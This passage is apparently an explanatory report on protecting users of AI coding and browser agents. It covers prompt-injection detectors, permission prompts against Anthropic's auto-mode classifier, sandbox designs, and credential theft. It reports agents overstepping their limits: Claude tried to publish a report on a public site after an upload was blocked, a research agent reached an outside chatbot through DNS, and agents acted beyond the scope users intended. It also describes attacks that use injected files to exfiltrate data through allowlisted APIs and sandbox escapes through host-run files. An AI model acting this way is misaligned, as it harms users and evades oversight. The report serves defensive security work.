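The agent's own model identifies which sources each piece of text used, because attaching every site from the session to every piece of text would cause constant false alarms. Labels from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored at least 0.955 for agreement with human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a weaker model scored lower. In the benchmark, SOPGuard reduced leaks in BrowserOS to zero, and tasks took 2 to 6 per cent longer.

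Wang and colleagues' figure of zero does not count transfers that the user approves as violations, so a user who clicks Approve out of habit could still send her bank details to a stranger. Attacks aimed at the labelling step slightly raised the leak rate. SOPGuard checks the text that an agent types, so it would probably miss information that the agent reveals by choosing an option.

### How well the safeguards perform

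Wang and colleagues tested five detectors that look for injected instructions in web pages, and none had both few misses and few false alarms. One of the better ones, WebSentinel, missed at most 1 per cent of the malicious pages but flagged between 6 and 44 per cent of the clean ones, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed between 41 and 64 per cent of the malicious pages. These detectors also could not prevent accidental leaks, which involve no injected text.

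Anthropic reports much better results for its own combination of safeguards against attacks by professional testers. Its reported rates count only attacks that reached the model.

| Model | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (content checks from November 2025) |
| Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (current content and action checks) |
| Fable 5 | Not stated | 0.3% (current content and action checks) |

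The early content checks hardly helped Opus 4.5. The improvement since then comes partly from better models and partly from newer safeguards, which now also check each action against the user's request. Anthropic has also improved the content checks, so the figures do not show how much the action check contributes. The successful attacks on Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

Anthropic's safety guide also reports a success rate below 0.08 per cent for attacks in an internal test that combines techniques known to work. Both results are for attacks that Anthropic had already collected, and the company has retired an earlier collection because its newest models resisted every attack in it. An independent test would be more informative if it also counted accidental leaks. For comparison, Priyadarshini (2026), in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers*, reported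 in July that researchers had tricked four of seven popular AI browsers into handing over personal data.

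## Does asking the user for approval protect them?

Browser agents ask for confirmation before a few kinds of sensitive action, but coding tools at first asked about nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this a safe default but acknowledged that it kept developers from leaving a large task to run unattended. By August 2026, the company had concluded that an automated check protected most users better than approval prompts did.

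### The case for permission prompts

The harness shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer, so text that has fooled the model still has to get past a person. The developer also knows things that the software does not, such as what she meant by her request and which files belong to a colleague. If she understands each command before she approves it, an attacker needs her consent as well as the model's cooperation. (This assumes that the prompt describes the action correctly, which has not always been true.)

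Developers' own accounts partly support this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they did so for unexpected requests, which would put their attention where it is most needed. But only 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own habits generously, so the true figures are probably worse.

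Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 per cent of the rest. Chance could easily explain this difference.

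Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who had not). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and answer more prompts.

### What users do with the prompts

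Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer for Codex, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1 per cent of requests in a sample of the company's own traffic.

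To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

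The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the total only slightly, to 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

Testers also got worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to a question they have answered many times. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a tool that asks more often can be less safe, because after 300 routine requests a reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one too.

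Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. An experiment with different prompts had a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

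Yan's figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described everyday actions in plain language, and users should have refused more than a third of them, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many good ones. Still, Yan's figure suggests that people do better when a prompt describes what will happen than when it shows a line of shell code. Another of Yan's groups set standing rules in advance and received fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked less of the unwanted behaviour. Cutting the number of prompts therefore does not by itself make people read the remaining ones.

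Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is much the same because an interpreter will run whatever code it receives. If those are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let almost any code run without approval. Sixty-two per cent had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

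*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command, such as one to run a setup script, but not what it would do to the user's files.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sends risky-looking actions to a classifier, which is a second model that decides whether to allow them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of the decision:

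1. The harness applies the user's own rules for what to allow, refuse or ask about. It sets aside broad rules that would permit arbitrary code.
2. It approves actions that only read, and most file edits inside the project, without consulting the classifier.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.

Exempting edits to project files from approval saves time, and Anthropic reasons that the user can review them later in version control. More of the checking must therefore happen in code review.

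The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks the action when uncertain. If it blocks, a slower stage reasons through the same material and may overrule it. Both stages receive the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the tool output because injected text usually arrives there.

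What the user has authorised matters as much as what the command does. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, some rules are absolute, including the one against sending private data to outside destinations. The user can override others by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic also ignores any auto mode rules in the project's own settings files, since a stranger's repository could otherwise include exceptions for itself.

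When auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to ordinary permission prompts until the user approves an action. If nobody is present, the action does not run and the agent continues without it.

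Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In late October the company began extending it to most of its other apps on those plans. Anthropic now states that, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or in VS Code start in auto mode unless a setting overrides it. Codex has a comparable feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". A second agent answers the requests that would have gone to the user, and the sandbox's limits stay the same.

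### Ten dangerous commands in 100,000

Anthropic published three error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff, which Anthropic counts as false positives. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that something the user had said authorised the action.

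Dangerous commands are rare, so even a low false-positive rate produces many more false alarms than real catches. Suppose that an organisation's agents run 100,000 commands and that ten of them are dangerous. Users who performed like the testers would stop

10 × 0.136 ≈ 1.4

of the ten, and auto mode would stop

10 × 0.89 = 8.9.

At the March rate, it would also block

99,990 × 0.004 ≈ 400

harmless commands.

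| | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users answering every prompt | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
| Auto mode | 8.9 | 1.1 | About 400 |

Only about one in 46 blocked commands would be dangerous. This would be intolerable if each block stopped the work, but the agent usually finds another way to do the task. If people had to answer 100,000 prompts instead, they would reject about 3,000 at the current rate of 3 per cent, many of them for reasons unrelated to danger.

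The example combines rates from different tests, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. The 13.6 and 89 per cent come from the study with paid testers. The 0.4 per cent comes from Anthropic's staff five months earlier, when the classifier ran on an older model. The choice of ten dangerous commands is arbitrary. With the March miss rate of 17 per cent, auto mode would stop 8.3 of the ten, compared with about 0.5 for users late in a long session.

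### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic commissioned the study of testers and published it to justify a change to its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not harm them, and a developer with her own files at stake might look harder. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and many real users have turned the prompts off. The gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent is so wide that these limitations are unlikely to reverse it for plainly dangerous commands.

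Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. In adversarial testing by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the improved classifier missed 7 per cent of attacks.

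An independent test found much higher error rates on a subtler kind of mistake. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. The requests often left it unclear whose files or jobs the user meant. When an agent proposed to act on more than the user intended, its automated checker usually approved the action.

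| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | The same actions after the user's request stated the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% |

The checkers could hardly have done well on the original requests, because for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the restriction appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model as the checker did not solve the problem. Adding a sentence to the request that named the permitted owner, environment and component helped far more, and the checkers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

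The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous, and Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from its answer key, so real users would probably write less complete ones. Claude Code's 54 per cent is also based on only 24 actions. Still, the test supports one part of the case for permission prompts, that the user knows things the software needs. With a prompt, the user can supply that knowledge only rather late, after the agent has chosen a command, and she has to work out for herself that a job number in the command belongs to someone else.

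The results also show that withholding tool output from the classifier can make it miss wrong actions. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name is in the output of an earlier command. With the scope stated, checkers that could not see such output missed 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations, and adding it cut the figure to 4 per cent. Anthropic accepts some misses of this kind so that text injected into tool output cannot reach its classifier directly.

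### Questions that people answer better

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so a developer can compare it with what she wanted. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey seem to supervise similarly. Their most common reason for stepping in was that an agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), while only about a third mentioned a risky or destructive command.

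A user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so a rejection does not necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Users also approve a plan before the agent does much of the work, so their approval cannot cover what the agent does after it later reads a stranger's text. Reviewing plans is a promising way to catch misunderstandings, but nobody has yet shown that it catches attacks.

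Prompts could also describe effects instead of commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running a command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In one example, the user asked for a deployment tool to run. Auto mode allowed the command, which matched the request, but the report showed that the tool had also overwritten some source code. The approver in these tests was a model, but a person could read the same reports, which were typically under a kilobyte.

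Users can keep a few prompts while leaving the rest to auto mode. For example, a rule can require Claude Code to ask before every push to a shared repository, and the classifier cannot override it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users may find it hard to decide in advance which actions need a prompt. When Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules.

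Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it let through 11 per cent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study and wants more independent confirmation of the company's results. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety depends less on a person or model recognising a bad command in time.

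## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it let through?

A developer who, like Willison, wants to run agents where they can do little harm will usually need a sandbox. A person or classifier reviewing commands has to recognise each dangerous one, but a sandbox applies the same limits to every command, whatever prompted it. It does not restrict what the agent does within those limits, so its protection depends on where they are set and on what other programs do with the files and data that cross them.

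### Files and network

File isolation limits which files a process can read or change, and network isolation limits which machines it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both. Suppose a developer's agent follows instructions injected into a bug report. If the agent can contact any address, it can send out every file it can read, including the developer's SSH keys. If it can write to any folder, it can alter a file that an unrestricted program will later run, and that program can use the network freely.

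Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands' access to files and the network. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, which make the operating system block forbidden actions. The same limits apply to every program a command starts, such as a test suite or a package's install script. Commands can write only in the project folder unless the user allows more. They can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards requests to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones.

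In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, because commands that stay inside its limits can run without approval. Fewer prompts are a benefit because people pay little attention to a long series of them, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

Anthropic says that a compromised Claude Code cannot steal the user's SSH keys when the sandbox is on. With the default settings, this protection depends entirely on the network limit, because sandboxed commands can still read most files on the computer. Blocking access to the folder that contains the keys adds a second protection.

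Anthropic documents several other gaps. The sandbox does not cover Claude's built-in file reading and editing tools, which follow the permission rules instead. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Docker, which many projects need, does not work inside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Most of these exceptions keep the tool usable on ordinary projects. An organisation can turn some of them off, for example by making Claude Code stop if the sandbox is unavailable.

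A network limit also has to cover every route out of the sandbox. Ghosh cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS.

### Three strengths of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much of the host computer they share with the code inside. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs open files, start other programs and connect to the network by making requests to the kernel, called system calls. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of these calls can give a program control of the whole computer.

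An operating-system sandbox such as Seatbelt or bubblewrap restricts what ordinary processes can do. A container gives processes their own view of the files, the network and other running programs, but they still use the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on hardware simulated by a program on the host called the virtual machine monitor. A microVM is a virtual machine reduced to the essentials so that it starts quickly.

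| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the host still exposes | Its kernel, plus any files and local services that the rules allow | Its kernel, some details of its hardware, and shared folders | The virtual machine monitor and shared folders |
| Main cost | Writing correct rules; some programs fail | Building and updating an image of the software inside | Starting a second system; sharing files and network ports with it |
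| Main assumption | The rules cover everything dangerous, and the kernel enforces them | Code in the container cannot exploit a flaw in the host's kernel | Code in the machine cannot exploit a flaw in the monitor |

Operating-system sandboxes can add very little overhead. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that needs no administrator privileges. It added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup, and the Redis database ran inside it at normal speed. Ghosh puts the startup time of Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is still short compared with most agent jobs. For a developer, setting up tools and files inside a virtual machine is probably a bigger burden than the startup delay.

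Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one Linux machine. One used containers, three used microVMs, and one used gVisor, which handles most system calls itself. Claude.ai also uses gVisor.

| | Container | gVisor | Three microVM products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of system call that reached the host in a data-processing job | 62 | 41 | 8, 13 and 25 |
| Checks that revealed details of the host, out of 28 | 10 | 2 | 1, 0 and 0 |
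| Kernel features linked to past attacks that code could reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 12, 7 and 11 |

The microVMs used the fewest kinds of system call on the host and revealed the least about it. The last row appears to conflict with this because most of the features it counts belong to the microVM's own kernel, whereas in a container they belong to the host. An attacker who exploits one of these features in a microVM gains control of the microVM but must still escape it to reach the host.

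The container probably did worse than it needed to, because that product ran its containers in a mode that turns off some of Docker's standard protections. But any container shares the host's kernel, which exposes the host to every kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel flaws over two years. Of the 16 published flaws in runc, the program that starts most containers, 13 allowed some form of escape.

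Virtual machine monitors have flaws too. Between January and late May 2026, the developers of two monitors, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, disclosed a total of three flaws of a kind that could lead to an escape. Fixes were available for all three, but two of the products tested still used monitor versions adopted more than a year earlier. The third microVM product's monitor had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov sensibly don't count this in its favour, since few people seem to have looked for any.

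This evidence supports choosing a microVM over a container for hostile code. It is less clear whether a microVM is also better than Seatbelt. Prasakis (2026) argues in *SideKernel* that the choice depends on the threat, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but can enforce a strict policy on what a process may do. A strict Seatbelt policy might well protect a developer's keys better than a virtual machine that shares her entire home folder.

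### Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Cowork because it does not expect office workers to judge shell commands. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, files and processes. On the user's computer, it can access only the folder that the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

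Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms. Two work from outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still hold if the agent took full control of the machine. Anthropic keeps the other four simple because the outer two provide most of the protection. None of the six protects the contents of the shared folder, which a compromised agent could still damage.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent loop ran inside the machine, where Claude worked as an ordinary Linux user. No process outside the machine could let a command run without restrictions. Claude Code has such a process, which decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected instruction or a careless approval can lead it to run a command outside the sandbox.

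In the first version of Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so whenever the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and the agent could not help fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. The agent can now respond and help with debugging even if the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic says the move had little effect on security, because the machine still limits which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. This is a reasonable judgement about the code, but the move gave up part of what Anthropic had valued in the first design. The harness now acts on the model's requests from outside the machine, so users have to rely on it to send every risky action into the machine.

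Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the standard components, including the virtual machine software, had been dependable. But in July, TNW's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that researchers had crossed the boundary of Cowork's local virtual machine. Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*.

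### Sandboxes built for coding agents

Many developers use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38 per cent) ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of the 35 who had never used one, 60 per cent had never considered it, and 26 per cent thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

The survey was informal, and Prasakis recruited many of the respondents through personal contacts. A third worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may be lower. But Codex sandboxes its commands by default, so some people who answered "never" may have used a sandbox without knowing. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints concerned network connections, setting everything up again inside the sandbox, and sharing files with the host.

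Prasakis's SideKernel is meant to remove these obstacles on a Mac. It starts a microVM with the developer's current folder already shared and Claude Code already installed and logged in. Ghosh's Tracekit Box is much stricter. Its microVM has no network card, and everything that enters or leaves must pass through a few channels that the host controls. There, a separate program called the signer allows or blocks commands, connections and file changes, and keeps a signed record.

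Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe a third system, Terok, which normally runs each task in a container. They at first assumed the container would be enough, but soon added a firewall, a store that keeps credentials out of the container, and a "gateway", a local copy of the repository where the agent's changes wait for review.

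| | SideKernel | Tracekit Box | Terok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | MicroVM on a Mac | MicroVM on Linux | Container, with an experimental microVM option |
| Assumed hostile | The agent, with full control inside the sandbox | Everything inside the microVM | The agent, instructions in what it reads, and the code it writes |
| Trusted | The Mac and the virtual machine monitor | The host, the signer and the person who approves connections | The host, its kernel and the container software |
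| Network | Open, or closed except for Anthropic's API | A list of allowed addresses; a person decides on others | Closed by default; the user allows addresses |
| How work returns | Directly, through the shared folder | As a patch that the signer checks file by file | Through the gateway, after the user's review |
| Published results | 19 of 23 usability tests passed | 13 of 13 end-to-end checks passed | None |

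The three threat models exclude different things. Terok's excludes container escapes, so it offers no defence against a kernel flaw unless the user chooses the microVM option. SideKernel protects the Mac well, but it can protect the project's contents only while the network is closed. It has no list of other allowed addresses yet, so in the job from the first section, the developer would have to open the network completely to download the new package. An injected instruction could then send out any file in the project.

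The published results also measure different things. SideKernel scored the same as Docker Sandboxes, a commercial product, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12 tests each. But the tests check whether a sandbox has a feature, such as letting users paste an image into it, not whether an attack can escape it. Prasakis also chose the tests and built one of the products, though the pass rules were fixed in advance and left little room for judgement.

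Tracekit Box's results are more relevant to security. The 13 checks used a real microVM, and most tested its controls. For example, the system refused a connection to a cloud provider's internal address and stopped a secret from leaving in the wrong part of a request. Ghosh also found nine flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. The most serious flaw could have sent a credential to the wrong website. Ghosh fixed all nine but has not measured the system's speed or tested it against a capable agent told to escape.

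### What an allowed domain permits

Most agent jobs need some network access, so a sandbox usually has an allowlist of permitted domains. Cowork's list has to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork needs Anthropic's model to run. An outside party showed Anthropic that a user's files could get out through this entry alone.

In the reported attack, a malicious file in the shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them through Anthropic's Files API, a service for storing files. The virtual machine worked as designed, but Cowork's proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist. The request used the attacker's key, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account.

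Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry is better understood as permission to use every function available at that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own API so that Claude could run, it also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The flaw in Claude Code's web-fetching tool, which treated all of Hugging Face as approved, came from the same mistake.

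Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept requests to the Anthropic API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the token Cowork issued to that machine for the session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the check in the machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

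This fix works because Cowork needs to reach only one account at Anthropic. Other services need their own rules. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy checks the agent's Git operations and allows a push only to the branch set for the job. For the developer in the running example, this would be much safer than allowing all of github.com, which Anthropic's documentation describes as too broad. But it takes more work, because somebody has to write and maintain a rule for every service an agent uses.

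Even a careful rule may not cover what happens after a request reaches its destination. Ghosh warns that some package services fetch material from other addresses at a caller's request, so data sent to an allowed service can reach those addresses too. Tracekit Box controls which hosts the agent contacts, but mostly does not check what the agent sends them.

Mistakes are also common in the proxies that enforce these rules. The part of Cowork that failed was an allowlist proxy Anthropic had written itself, and the company now advises particular caution with custom components. In Ghosh's results, six of the nine flaws that fuzzing found in Tracekit Box were in its network proxy.

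### When the host trusts the agent's files

A coding agent has to produce files that the developer can use outside the sandbox, and through those files it can influence what happens there. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes escapes from the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so it did not have to break the sandbox itself.

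Several of the escapes, like the IDEsaster attacks, relied on editors and other tools that act automatically on project files. Others involved background services with more access than the agent, or commands that a tool treated as safe based on their names, without checking their options.

Cohen and colleagues show that such attacks can succeed even when the sandbox around the agent works, because the harm happens in a different program. TNW's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* notes that the pattern is old but that finding it in four tools from three vendors is new. Cohen and colleagues list the flaws in Cursor and Codex as fixed. Google downgraded two reports about Antigravity because it considered the problems hard to exploit.

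Even when an agent can write other systems' future inputs, the sandbox still blocks direct access to everything outside it, so an attacker also needs a program on the host that will act on the right kind of file. Cohen and colleagues go too far in concluding that such an agent "was never sandboxed in the first place", but they are right that the possible damage includes whatever the host will do with the agent's output. They work at Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors this kind of handover between an agent and other programs.

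A stronger sandbox does little about this if the agent and the host share a folder. Cowork and SideKernel give the agent direct access to the user's folder, so a program on the host can react to a new file as soon as the agent writes it. Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project instead. The changes return as a patch after the job stops, and the patch cannot alter files that control automated workflows, Git or certain editor tasks without the user's explicit consent.

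Terok's gateway also keeps changes out of the main repository until a person has reviewed them. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this review is not easy, especially if the agent has tried to hide something, though the user can check the finished result instead of every step. A problem that the reviewer misses can do harm as soon as the developer runs the tests from her normal account.

### What security software can no longer observe

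Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack, such as a program reading files it has no reason to open. Anthropic reports that companies evaluating Cowork asked why their EDR software could not inspect it. The virtual machine that confines the agent's code also keeps the EDR software out, so Cowork appears on the host as a single process, with the activity inside it hidden.

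Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring. A company relying on these logs would learn of an attack only after it happened. Operating-system sandboxes should be easier to monitor, because the commands inside them run as ordinary processes on the host. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better visibility, and a security team that must monitor every computer could reasonably prefer the weaker sandbox.

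Some sandboxes keep their own records. Terok logs its firewall's decisions. In Prasakis's comparison, only Docker Sandboxes showed the user which domains the sandbox had connected to. SideKernel does not yet log what the agent does or which addresses it contacts.

Tracekit Box records the most, but only at its exits. Ghosh decided against a monitor inside the microVM because an agent with full control there could stop it or feed it false information. In a demonstration, the system produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. If a command starts a script that runs a hundred other commands, Tracekit Box records the first command and anything that later crosses an exit. An investigator could learn which addresses the agent had contacted and which files it had tried to change on the host, but not which programs the script had run inside the microVM.

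## How can an agent use a credential without exposing it?

A sandbox can keep credential files away from an agent, but the job in the running example still needs a model API key and a GitHub token. Both are usually bearer secrets, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them.

An attacker who steals a bearer secret gets a copy that works on their own machine, without the agent. An attacker can also misuse the secret without seeing it, by getting the agent to act with it. Theft is easier to prevent, because the agent is supposed to use the credential but seldom needs a copy of it.

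### Where the tools keep credentials

On macOS, Claude Code stores its login in the Keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for secrets. According to Anthropic, it uses a file that only the user's account can read on Linux, and a file with the same protection as the user's profile folder on Windows. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that in version 2.1.257 the Linux file also contained access tokens for remote MCP servers, so someone who obtained that file could access several services.

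OpenAI's *Authentication* says that users can choose whether Codex caches its login in a plaintext file or in the operating system's credential store. Copilot's command-line tool uses the system keychain by default. GitHub says the tool offers to write the token to a plaintext file if there is no keychain.

| Where the secret is | Examples | What can normally read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | API keys and tokens that users set for Claude Code, Codex or Copilot | The harness and the programs it starts |
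| File in the user's home folder | Claude Code on Linux and Windows; Codex with file storage; Copilot without a keychain | Any process under the user's account, unless a sandbox blocks it |
| System keychain | Claude Code on macOS; Copilot by default; Codex if the user chooses it | Applications that the operating system lets in |
| Store outside the sandbox | Docker Sandboxes; GitHub credentials in Claude Code's cloud sessions | The proxy that adds the secret to requests |

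File permissions keep out other accounts on the computer, but they help little here because the agent's commands run under the user's own account. A keychain is better because it controls access for each application, as Docker's *Manage credentials* points out. It still protects little if the application that owns the secret gives it to any program that requests it.

Environment variables can also change which credential an agent uses. In Copilot's command-line tool, a GitHub token in the environment silently replaces the stored login, even if the user set it for another program. A developer who set a token with broad permissions for a deployment script may give Copilot the same permissions without noticing. Claude Code also uses an API key from the environment instead of a subscription login, but in interactive use it prompts the user once before doing so.

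### Malware that collects agent keys

Infostealers are malicious programs that search a computer for passwords and other valuable data and send them to criminals. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports on Aoki, an infostealer that the security company Symantec described on 15 October. Earlier versions stole data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers. The newest also steals Claude and Codex configuration files, login cookies for ChatGPT and Claude's desktop app, Amazon cloud credentials, and tokens for Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and other assistants.

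Thieves can sell a stolen AI key or run up charges on the victim's account. Stolen tokens may also give them access to the victim's repositories, cloud services and build pipelines.

Several other infostealers do the same. Rubín, in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, reports that his company's security software detected two of them, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of its users over three months. The figures count detections, not successful thefts, and the two groups of users may overlap. Rubín adds that the stolen folders often contain conversation histories, from which a thief can learn what projects and systems the tokens open. Apostol, in *Infostealer Evolves to Target AI Agents, OpenClaw Configurations*, describes a real infection in which the malware took a victim's entire OpenClaw configuration, including the agent's memory logs.

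This malware was already running on the victim's computer, so no agent had to make a mistake. The agent tools made the theft more rewarding by keeping valuable secrets in predictable places. Malware can also use these tools to help search for secrets. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a development tool, did this with AI command-line tools they found on developers' machines. The attack collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

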